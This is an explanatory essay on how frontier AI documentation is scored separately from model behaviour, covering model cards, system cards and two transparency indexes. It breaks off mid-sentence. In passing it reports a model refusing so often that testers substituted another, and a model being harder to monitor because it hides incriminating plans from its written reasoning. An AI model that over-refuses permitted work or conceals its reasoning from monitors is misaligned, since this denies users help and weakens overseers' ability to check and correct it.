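# How documentation and disclosure about frontier AI models are scored, and how this differs from testing what the models do

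## What is assessed, and why documents are scored apart from behaviour

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company that builds one usually publishes documents describing its intended use, how the company tested it, the results and the safeguards in place. Customers, regulators and researchers rely on these documents because few of them have the access or money to examine the models themselves. Several groups now score the documents, while other groups have long scored the models.

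Documentation and behaviour are measured separately, and a company can do well on either and badly on the other. Behavioural tests measure what a model does, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or cheats on tasks. A document score covers what the developer wrote down, who can read it and whether anyone else can check it.

### The documents and who writes them

Most of today's documents descend from the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a record of one to two pages. The team, mostly at Google, was responding to commercial face recognition that worked badly on darker-skinned women, a problem that came to light only after release, when the people affected complained. Their card has nine sections, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats, and its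 core is test results broken down by group. One of their worked examples, a detector of smiles in celebrity photographs, wrongly detected smiles on older men far more often than on any other group. "Model card" now covers any document in which a developer states a model's intended uses, test results and limits.

The datasheet does the same job for data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics. Dataset creators read the datasheet's questions before collecting any data and answer them as they go, to help people decide whether the data suits their purpose.

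The term "system card" has changed meaning. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) used it for an overview of a system's components and how they interact. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented the cards as a way to help everyday users puzzled by rankings and recommendations. Today a system card is a long document about a model as deployed, covering its safeguards, risk evaluations and release decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and separate periodic Risk Reports that cover all its models together.

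A technical report is a looser kind of document, written by a developer's researchers mainly for other researchers. For example, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on two of its gpt-oss-safeguard models covers how well they classify unsafe content and resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training), and how often they produce made-up information.

In a safety framework, written before any particular model, a developer states which risks it will test for and what it will do at given thresholds. A system card then reports where a new model falls relative to those thresholds. Frameworks differ widely in what they promise to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers and found that only three commit to ongoing public disclosure of their risk assessments. Developers also rewrite their frameworks, sometimes without announcing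 it, as *Silent Revision* (2026) discusses.

### One refusal rate, four questions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September and since succeeded by Fable 5.2, contains two refusal rates, one for harmful requests and one for harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

The question about behaviour is how often the model refuses. Anthropic sent the model harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of responses that gave no help with the harm, whether the model declined outright or steered towards something safe. The share was 94.67% through the API, the interface that software developers use, with no further instructions. It was 99.53% on claude.ai, the consumer site, where a standing set of instructions called a system prompt precedes every conversation. The same model thus failed on about one prompt in 19 through the API and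 about one in 210 on the site. It refused 0% of the harmless prompts through the API and 0.34% on the site.

Documentation is the written record of how a developer built, tested and released a model, whether or not the public can see it. Assessing it includes checking whether the developer recorded the refusal rate together with its test conditions. Anthropic does give the conditions, including the important one that the live product's additional safeguards were off. A reader who saw only "0% refusals of harmless requests" would expect a biologist to get answers, but LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* records refusals on every long-horizon task in the company's biology benchmarks. Both results can be right, because the prompts differ and the live product has a further layer of safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes this layer for the preceding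 Fable model as small automated classifiers that check for risky biology and send any request they flag to a less capable model.

A model's score also depends on how the tester counts refusals. Vals AI, which runs independent benchmarks, explains in *Claude Fable 5* that the model refused so often that the firm let an older model answer in its place. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this gave a score of 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures.

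Disclosure means making the record available to a named audience, which may be the public, customers or a regulator. Anyone can open the Fable 5.1 card, but much documentation stays inside the company. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML v0 Draft Chapter 2* (2021) calls such internal records vital because teams use them to communicate with one another. Disclosure can also be private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists information about models that companies use in-house. The list is meant for both public system cards and the private periodic reports that new laws in California, New York and the European Union call for. A developer could keep excellent records of its refusal tests and show them only to one regulator.

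Validation is evidence that lets someone other than the author check a documented claim, such as a reproducible test or an outside review. A document can be detailed without providing it. Mitchell and colleagues conceded at the outset that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets should not serve as proof of what a dataset contains. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and it describes the refusal test's prompts by subject and language without printing them. An outside testing firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts against the model and found its refusals on hacking tasks consistently restrictive. That result supports a related claim rather than the rate from the refusal test, and it is reported in Anthropic's own card.

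The answer to this last question also depends on how the model is released. Fable 5.1 is a closed model, which outsiders can use only through the developer's or a partner's service. Its users encounter safeguards that were turned off in Anthropic's test, and Anthropic can adjust those safeguards at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the same version, without added safeguards, as often as they like. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, distinguish open-weight from open-source models because developers of open-weight models typically withhold the training code and data. A foundation model is one that others can adapt to many uses, and frontier models are the most capable foundation models. An outsider who had the prompts could therefore rerun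 a refusal test on an open-weight model, but could not trace a bad result to the training data that caused it.

### Good and poor documents, good and poor behaviour

Since documents and behaviour vary separately, there are four combinations, and they leave different readers in quite different positions.

| | A regulator | A customer | A researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good documents, good behaviour | Can limit itself to spot checks | Can compare the test conditions with its own use | Has a result worth trying to reproduce |
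| Good documents, poor behaviour | Knows which fault to ask about, from the developer's own account | Can add safeguards or choose another model | Has a described failure to study |
| Poor documents, good behaviour | Cannot distinguish the model from a dangerous one without testing it | Discovers the good behaviour by trial, and may lose it at the next update | Must build the evidence from nothing |
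| Poor documents, poor behaviour | May hear of the fault only after an incident | Finds the fault in its own product | Finds the fault only with access and luck |

Real models do not fit neatly in one row, so "good behaviour" has to refer to something specific. Claude Opus 5 is a fair example of good documents with good behaviour, because Anthropic found that it cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison. But Anthropic also reported in the same card that it invents facts slightly more often than its predecessor.

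Good documents with poor behaviour is the most instructive combination, because the developer is disclosing results that count against it. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged Fable 5.1's conduct appropriate throughout in 60% of cases through the API, with a margin of 14 points either way, and in 94% on claude.ai. A company building a counselling app on the API needs to know that, since it must write the protective instructions itself. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was similarly frank about its GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short companion to the full system card, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it is less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. OpenAI revised the full card six days after release, and the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a new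 caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

When a model's documentation is poor, readers can't tell from it whether the model behaves well or badly. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models, in January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, and 75.2% had at least one safety-specific field. Many of the safety passages they read described no test protocol or observed failures and gave only a general disclaimer that the model may produce harmful content, which is equally true of safe and unsafe models.

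In this sample, documentation varied mostly with the company rather than the model. Cards from the same vendor clustered together, regardless of their popularity. A thin card may therefore reflect the company's usual practice more than the model it describes. This weakens the argument that missing results are probably bad because a developer would have published good ones.

### Whether to keep the scores apart

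One reason to score documentation and behaviour separately is that a combined score hides which of the two is weak. Suppose an assessor gives documentation D points out of 100 and behaviour B points out of 100, and publishes a weighted total T = wD + (1 − w)B. With equal weights, a developer with 90 for documentation and 60 for behaviour gets 75, and so does a developer with 60 for documentation and 90 for behaviour, although the first has written an honest account of a model that needs work and the second has a good model with little documentation. A combined score also lets a developer offset each point lost on behaviour with (1 − w)/w extra points on documentation. With equal weights, one point offsets one point, and rewriting a model card is usually easier than retraining a model. Good test results can likewise make up for poor disclosure.

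A combined score can also penalise a company for disclosing poor results. Assessors often have to take behavioural figures from the developer's own documents. When they do, a company that publishes a disappointing refusal rate loses points for it and scores below a company that publishes nothing, unless the assessor penalises missing figures heavily. With separate scores, the company that published the rate gets full credit for disclosure and a low mark for the rate itself.

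*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scores public documentation out of 100, with one point for information on refusals. It classes each entry as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, so a card that fully reported a poor refusal rate would earn the same point as one that fully reported an excellent rate. That is correct for a documentation score, but it means the total is not a safety rating. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also scores only disclosure, while the AI Safety Index grades disclosure and behaviour under separate headings.

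One objection to scoring documents separately is that complete documentation does not in itself make anyone safer. Any value disclosure has comes from leading to safer models, so it is unclear why it should have its own score. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), on child sexual abuse material, argues that disclosing safeguards works only if release depends on having them, and developers can currently release models without any. Worse, a public record of which models have protections also helps offenders find models that lack them.

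The objection is right that disclosure is a means to safer behaviour, but it does not follow that the scores should be merged. Writing the document may itself change the model. The same paper on abuse material describes the model card as a natural pause at which developers assess their safeguards, and Gebru and colleagues refused to automate datasheets because they wanted creators to reflect and change course. Whether this happens often enough to matter is an empirical question, and it is the best reason to keep the scores apart, because testing whether disclosure leads to safer behaviour requires comparing the two. The objection does establish that a high disclosure score, without evidence on behaviour, is no reason to presume that a developer's model is safe.

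### Who wants disclosure, and for which decisions

If disclosure is a means to an end, its value depends on who uses it. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that a company should decide who a disclosure is for and what decision it should inform before choosing its contents. Both have decades of experience with corporate sustainability reports. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. They say investors want to know about risks to a company's finances so they can allocate capital, while governments need to know about effects on society and the economy to make and enforce policy. Civil society groups look for information about effects on people to use in advocacy, and AI researchers want material for work on safety and security.

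Allison-Hope and Wallace would have reports include information that is material, a term from financial reporting. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. A refusal rate by policy area is material to a school choosing a chatbot, but probably not to a pension fund, which would get more from knowing who on the board is responsible for risk. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want reports to be comparable between companies, consistent from year to year and published on a regular schedule. System cards fit the last requirement poorly because companies publish them whenever they release a model.

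Demand from users has so far done little to improve documentation. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that developers would fill in model cards because users would compare them before choosing a model. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, downloads had almost no relation to the depth of documentation (R² below 0.01, meaning that popularity accounted for under 1% of the variation). The study covered only open-weight models, and large corporate buyers of closed models may well be pickier about documentation.

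*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Public information also rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. Those conclusions would often be more useful to a regulator or an insurer than a longer system card.

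Anyone who designs a scoring scheme therefore has to decide, knowingly or not, which reader it is for. Mamirov and colleagues give refusals and energy use one point each out of a hundred. A child-safety charity would want more weight on refusals, while an environmental regulator would want more on energy use.

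## Scoring a model card or system card for completeness

To score the documents for one model, an assessor must determine whether a card exists, whether it was published by the time the model was released, which of the expected topics it covers, and in how much depth. People get the first two wrong, even though they seem to require only a web search and a check of the dates. The other two need a rubric, which is a full set of questions with their weights and scoring rules.

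### Existence and timing

An online thread in July 2026 compared developers by the length of their safety documents. It listed 319 pages for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 26 for Google's Gemini 3 and none for Gemini 3.5. The first three counts roughly match the developers' own files.

| Model | Pages, per the thread | What the developer published | Date | Pages in the file |
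|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 319 | System card | 9 June 2026, corrected up to 25 June | 317 |
| GPT-5.6 | 77 | System card | 9 July 2026 | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26 | Safety framework report, separate from the model card | November 2025 | 25 and a cover |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None found | Model card | May 2026 | 7 |

The small differences probably come from revisions. An outside archive's note, Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, also lists the Fable 5 card at 319 pages, so an earlier version may have been two pages longer. OpenAI published a preview card on 26 June, before its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the 77-page count is most likely for the preview. The Gemini 3 figure matches Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), in which Google explains why it concluded that the model had reached none of its danger thresholds.

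The entry for Gemini 3.5 was wrong, at least if a model card counts. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) to 19 May. Handy AI's *Model Drop*, a newsletter review from around 20 May, likewise said that Google had published no safety card for the model. It also criticised Google for giving no classifications under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's policy.

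The thread can be read more charitably, because its count for Gemini 3 included the separate safety framework report, and there was apparently no such report for 3.5 Flash. Google argued in the 3.5 Flash card that the model had no meaningful new capabilities compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had already assessed. It also added some testing on hacking. In July, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed a report only for Gemini 3 Pro. A scoring scheme therefore has to name the document assessors should look for, and it should let them record "not found", which is a weaker claim than "does not exist".

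Companies have promised to publish a model's documentation by the time they release it, and California law now requires this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been released and still had no model card a week after a spokesperson called one "forthcoming". When the card appeared, an AI governance expert criticised it as meagre, and Google told Fortune that it would issue a fuller safety report "once per model family". OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

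The 2026 releases do better on timing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), published on launch day, already refers readers to the system card. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives the model's release date as 2 September, and Google's index gives the same date for the model's card.

It can be hard to tell how late a card was published. Google's index shows when each card was last updated, so the Gemini 2.5 Pro card now appears under 27 June 2025, and the index doesn't show how late the first version was. "Release" is also ambiguous. OpenAI published the preview card when a limited group got access to GPT-5.6 and the full card 13 days later, and in that time its list of the most important things to know grew from five to six. An assessor has to decide which of the two releases to measure lateness from.

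### Why length is a poor measure

The Fable 5 card is about four times as long as the GPT-5.6 card and 45 times as long as the one for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but these ratios show very little about how much each card discloses on a particular topic. Anthropic devotes about 120 pages to its alignment assessment, which covers whether the model acts against the intentions of its users or developer, more than 50 to capability benchmarks and 34 to the welfare of the model itself. It covers training data and process in four short paragraphs on page 12, where it states that it used a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. OpenAI covers the same subject in two paragraphs,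 so Anthropic's extra 237 pages add almost nothing on this topic.

A short card can make a developer's disclosure look less complete than it is, because the missing material may be in another document. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers who want to know what data went into the model to *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), which refers them to the 3.5 Flash card. The next card is *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which names the wrong model when it refers readers onward. The references end at a fifth document, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

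The final description is also too old. Google last updated the Gemini 3 Pro card in November 2025, but it gives Gemini 3.7 Flash a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 in some domains, so the older card can't describe any newer data that went into the later model.

So a rubric needs a rule about cross-references. The seven pages of the Gemini 3.5 Flash card contain nothing on training data, known limitations, acceptable use or mitigations, but Google has at least something on each if the earlier cards count. The same problem arises with OpenAI, which documents some models as addenda. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of cards, shows GPT-6.1 Terra as an addition to the GPT-6 Astra card. Crediting the earlier document seems right where the model hasn't changed in that respect, but the developer should have to state that it hasn't.

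Long cards also take up more of the reader's time. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards for the newsletter Free Systems and counted roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or two hours of reading each. Anthropic's were the longest. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, is below that average at about 28,000 words, according to the companion site, Free Systems' *Model Cards*.

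### How the AI Transparency Atlas scores coverage

Before writing the rubric for the AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about using a model appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. A program that looks for a heading called "Limitations" will therefore miss many limitations that are described under other headings.

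The team then drew up a rubric based on the EU AI Act's list of required technical documentation and on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its eight sections total 100 points.

| Section | Points | Items | Heaviest items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | 9 | Disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception (4 each) |
| Critical risk | 20 | 5 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber risk (5 each) |
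| Model details | 15 | 9 | Architecture (4) |
| Model data | 15 | 3 | Training dataset (7) |
| Intended use | 10 | 3 | Primary intended uses (5) |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | 3 | All equal (2 each) |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | 3 | Hardware, software (2 each) |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | 1 | Risk mitigation (4) |

The scoring is automatic. For each item, a program writes search queries and sends them to Perplexity's search service, which returns passages from cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models read the passages independently. Each labels the item "detailed" if the information is specific and usable, "mentioned" if it is vague, or "absent" if there is none, and the majority label stands. The program then computes a weighted sum:

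Score = Σ wᵢ · v(ℓᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the number of points available for item i, ℓᵢ is the item's majority label, and v converts the label into a number from 0 to 1. "Detailed" presumably counts as 1 and "absent" as 0. The paper gives no value for "mentioned", though Mamirov and colleagues write that superficial statements earn less than full ones. The project's live site, AI Transparency Atlas, instead gives an item all its points if the information is present and none if it is missing.

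This gap can greatly affect a card's score. A card that mentions every topic vaguely but covers none properly would score 100 if the site's rule treats a vague mention as present, 50 if "mentioned" were worth half, and close to 0 if it were worth next to nothing. The paper also leaves open what happens when the three models choose three different labels.

Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. By the paper's figures, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The largest gaps in documentation were on deceptive behaviour (148 points lost across the 50 models), hallucinations (124) and child safety evaluations (116).

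Each of those three items is worth four points, so the 50 models together could lose at most 200 points on each. All three totals are multiples of four, which is consistent with all-or-nothing scoring. If the team scored them that way, the search found nothing on deception for 37 of the 50 models, nothing on hallucinations for 31 and nothing on child safety testing for 29. The ranking of gaps also depends on the weights. Refusals are worth only one point per model, so the models could lose at most 50 points on them, too few to reach the top three even if no developer had reported any.

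### A worked example, and the trouble with weights

If a card is complete except for its three safety sections (critical risk, safety evaluation and risk mitigations), which are empty, it earns 15 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 5 = 51 points out of 100. It would get 62.5% (5/8) if all eight sections counted equally, or about 58% (21/36) if all the items did.

The weighting thus lowers the score of a card with no safety information by 11.5 points, from 62.5% under a plain average of sections to 51%. The weighting is meant to lower such a score, but 51% is still generous, and the colour key on the AI Transparency Atlas site labels anything from 50% to 79% "moderate coverage". A reader who looked at the eight section scores would see the three zeros immediately, whatever the weights.

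For real models, the weights can change who comes first. Applying both methods to the section scores on the site gives these totals:

| Model | Sections equal | Atlas weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.6 | 86.0 |
| Grok 4 | 90.0 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 83.8 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 70.1 | 61.0 |

Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, loses nine points under the weighting because it earned only 16% of the safety evaluation section, which is the kind of effect the designers hoped for. But Gemini 3 Pro falls from first to third only because of a judgment about which topics matter most.

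Mamirov and colleagues set the weights by their own judgement of importance for safety and governance, and some of the weights are hard to defend. Mitigations get 4 points in total, although OpenAI gave 11 of the GPT-5.6 card's 80 pages to safeguards, which are much of its case for releasing the model. The results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, get 1 point, while a token count gets 2. The first eight models shown on the site all have full marks for mitigations, so that section doesn't distinguish between them.

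Mamirov and colleagues refer to 23 subsections throughout the paper, but their table and the site both list 36. Someone trying to reproduce the published scores would need to know which list the program used.

### Complete and uninformative, complete and wrong

Documentation can get a high coverage score while giving little information. On the AI Transparency Atlas site, GPT-5 scores 86.7% for model data, or 13 of 15 points, which requires full credit for both the training dataset and its processing. Yet OpenAI's usual account of its training data, which it repeats for GPT-5.6, lists broad categories such as publicly available information and information from partners. A reader can't tell from this list whether OpenAI trained on a particular book.

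The Atlas's scores for xAI are even odder. It gives Grok 3 full marks for critical risk and Grok 4 full marks for safety evaluation. But Campsie and colleagues, who read the cards themselves, describe Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index also rates xAI far lower than the Atlas does. The Atlas's scores may be high because it searches the whole public web, so a passing remark in a blog post could earn points meant for a proper account. A search can also miss a document, as people did with the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, and the program would then record the topic as absent.

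Human scorers could catch both kinds of error by checking a sample. Mamirov and colleagues report running the program on many types of model, which shows that it works on varied documents, but they report no comparison with human judgements. Agreement among the three language models is only weak evidence that the scores are correct, because all three read the same search results.

The team discusses how developers could game the score by writing for the heavily weighted sections and neglecting the rest. Its proposed defence is to score vague statements lower than specific ones, but that depends on partial scores, which the site doesn't give.

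Even a perfect coverage score would not show that the developer's statements are true. In its change log for the Fable 5 card, Anthropic disclosed errors it had made. The executive summary had rated alignment risk "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low". The card had also described a change to a benchmark's grading that was not yet in effect when Anthropic ran the tests. Both passages were specific, so they would have counted as "detailed" before and after the correction.

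A card can also accurately report a conclusion that is later revised. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low in the card for the 5.1 models, citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The June card's lower estimate did not make that card less complete.

### Why the reported tests are hard to compare

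Even two complete cards may not let someone choosing between two models compare their results. Campsie and colleagues tried to make this comparison by condensing each card into something like a Pokémon card, and found that developers often run different tests. When two developers do report the same benchmark, they may use different subsets of the tasks, different tools or a different amount of reasoning by the model. Many familiar benchmarks also no longer separate the best models, whose scores now bunch near the top. Replacing them with harder tests helps, but breaks the comparison with older models.

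Campsie and colleagues acknowledge that a test only one company uses may be a good test, and that developers often write new ones because the old ones no longer capture the risk. OpenAI did so when its standard tests for disallowed content became too easy, and built a new set from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. On the self-harm part of that set, GPT-5.6 Sol produced acceptable responses 94.5% of the time. That figure isn't comparable to Fable 5.1's refusal rate of 94.67% through the API, because OpenAI used deliberately difficult conversations on a single subject, while Anthropic's prompts covered many subjects.

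Results from a single developer can be just as hard to compare. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 75 attempts. Some earlier Gemini models had only 10 to 30 attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a challenge about 18% of the time with 10 attempts and about 78% with 75. Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools, and acknowledged that the changes rule out a strict comparison with its older models.

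Google's Flash model cards report most safety results only as changes from the previous model. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card, for example, reports a 3.9% improvement over Gemini 3 Flash on text safety but gives no rate for either model. Readers can't add up the changes across cards, because Google DeepMind warns that it has revised the tests and that results in different cards are not directly comparable.

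A developer that reports rival models' scores may run the tests itself or copy published figures. Anthropic mostly takes other companies' numbers from their own publications or public leaderboards. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation*, a separate methods document for Gemini 3.5 Flash, describes a similar mix of sources. On Google's own test of long-context recall, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 71.6% in the July card for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 81.5% in the August card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The score for Gemini 3.6 Flash was 91.8% in both. Neither card explains why Claude's score rose by about ten points, and both would receive the same credit under a rubric like the Atlas.

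Mamirov and colleagues propose that developers publish a shared core of 20 to 30 fields in a machine-readable format, including the exact name of each benchmark. This would address the problem of the 947 section names and make missing results easy to spot. To make comparisons meaningful, the fields would also have to record the number of attempts, the tools, the reasoning effort, the safeguards in place and who ran the test.

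## Scoring a developer on 100 disclosure questions: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders want to know many things about an AI company that rarely appear in a model card, such as what it pays for training data, how many people use its models and how often it bans users who break its rules. The Foundation Model Transparency Index therefore scores the whole company, using 100 yes-or-no questions about what it has disclosed. Each question is worth one point toward the company's score.

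Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) run the index with colleagues at other universities. They launched it in October 2023, scoring ten companies, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). The third edition came out on 9 December 2025, when Stanford HAI announced it in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). There seems to be no 2026 edition yet.

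### From 23 invitations to 13 scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides its questions, which it calls indicators, into three groups. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, mainly data, labour and computing power. The 30 model indicators cover the model's design, the tests of its capabilities and risks, and its release. The 36 downstream indicators cover who uses the model, what the developer forbids and how it responds when something goes wrong. Every indicator counts equally, so larger groups make up more of the total score.

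In late April 2025 the team began contacting 23 companies, asking each for a report that answered all 100 questions about its flagship model. Seven agreed and had four weeks to write it, or up to six if they asked for more time. The team itself compiled reports for six others it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The remaining ten got no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company objected that this kind of transparency doesn't suit a business that sells to other businesses, although the three companies with the highest scores all sell to other businesses.

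For the six reports it compiled, the team searched the companies' own websites, papers and code repositories, and had an AI agent search the same sources for anything the team had missed. Press coverage didn't count. Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator and discussed each disagreement until they settled it. The team sent all 13 companies their draft scores with the reasons, and many replied with corrections, further disclosures and requests for meetings. The team set the final scores after this exchange.

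### What earns a point

For each indicator, Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives the question, the condition for earning the point, an invented example answer, IBM's own answer and the reason for the score. One indicator asks developers that collect data from the web to name their crawler and explain how site owners can opt out. IBM named its crawler, IBMCrawlerBot, and explained that it obeys robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell crawlers what not to access. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and tells site owners how to block it. Both companies got the point, which was the only one of the 12 on data acquisition that OpenAI earned.

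Another indicator reads: "Is the size of the data used in building the model disclosed?" To get this point, a company must give a number to at least one significant figure, with separate numbers for text, images and so on. A description such as "a large dataset" doesn't qualify. IBM reported 12 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

Other points are easier to earn. On payments for licensed data, IBM wrote that it pays three suppliers a licence fee and that its contract with a fourth forbids disclosure. It got full credit because a contractual ban counts as an answer under the rules. A developer can also earn the point on how its data workers are paid and protected by saying that it doesn't know.

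A company can also earn points by stating that it doesn't do what a question asks about. IBM earned five of its data acquisition points by reporting that it doesn't train on its customers' prompts (two points) and that it acquired no new data made by people (three points). Both statements are informative, but five points is more than a third of xAI's total score, and a company that uses human-made data would have to describe its suppliers, instructions, wages and labour protections to earn the same three points.

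An indicator's label can also describe more disclosure than its scoring rule requires. IBM got the point for describing its data well enough for outsiders to replicate, even though some of its datasets are private, because the rule requires nothing for data a developer made itself. The training compute figure IBM gave is for Granite 3.0 8B, but the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model being assessed.

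The score does not depend on how well the model behaves. On the indicator for risk evaluation, IBM listed results between 0.81 and 0.87 for seven kinds of harm, where higher is better, but it would have earned the same point with results of 0.2. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* opens with the total score of 95 as evidence of that leadership, but the score supports only the narrower claim that IBM answers questions about how it builds and sells Granite.

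### The 2025 results

The mean score was 40.69, and the spread was enormous.

| Company | Model | Report written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 |
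| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | 14 |

One passage of the paper puts Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but only 46 and 31 produce the published mean.

Companies disclosed least about what went into their models. They averaged 9.2 of the 34 upstream points (27%), 13.8 of the 30 model points (46%) and 17.8 of the 36 downstream points (49%). By topic, they scored lowest on the properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages, earning 15% of the points on average. The next lowest scores were for data on how people use the models (25%), training compute (26%) and the models' impact, meaning which people, firms and governments use them and in what products (29%). Ten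 of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Scores were higher for acceptable use policies, which list what users may and may not do (69%), and every company published its terms of use and a change log.

Companies have reasons not to disclose their inputs. Copyright holders are suing several of them over training data, and a rival could learn from the details of their computing. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 indicators, that the information is proprietary. Google argued more specifically that details about data would help people who want to poison it, and that compute figures, combined with other facts about a model, would help competitors and attackers reverse-engineer the model.

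Wan and colleagues doubt that such pressures explain much, because companies under the same pressures behave so differently. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The researchers conclude that the main factor is how much a company cares about transparency.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because the companies don't have the same amount to lose. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put its model at $7–8 million. Knowing how to build a $10 million model would help competitors much less than knowing how to build o3. Wan and colleagues also observe that companies disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

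The four companies that sell mainly to businesses also scored higher, averaging 68 compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask where the data came from. But the groups are so small that IBM's score alone can change an average substantially.

The best-known American developers ranked in the middle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took five of the six places from fourth to ninth. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic didn't. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but see little benefit in a high one.

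### How far the scorers agreed

The two scorers disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 decisions, so they agreed on 89.4%. That overstates their reliability, because two people who both answer "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

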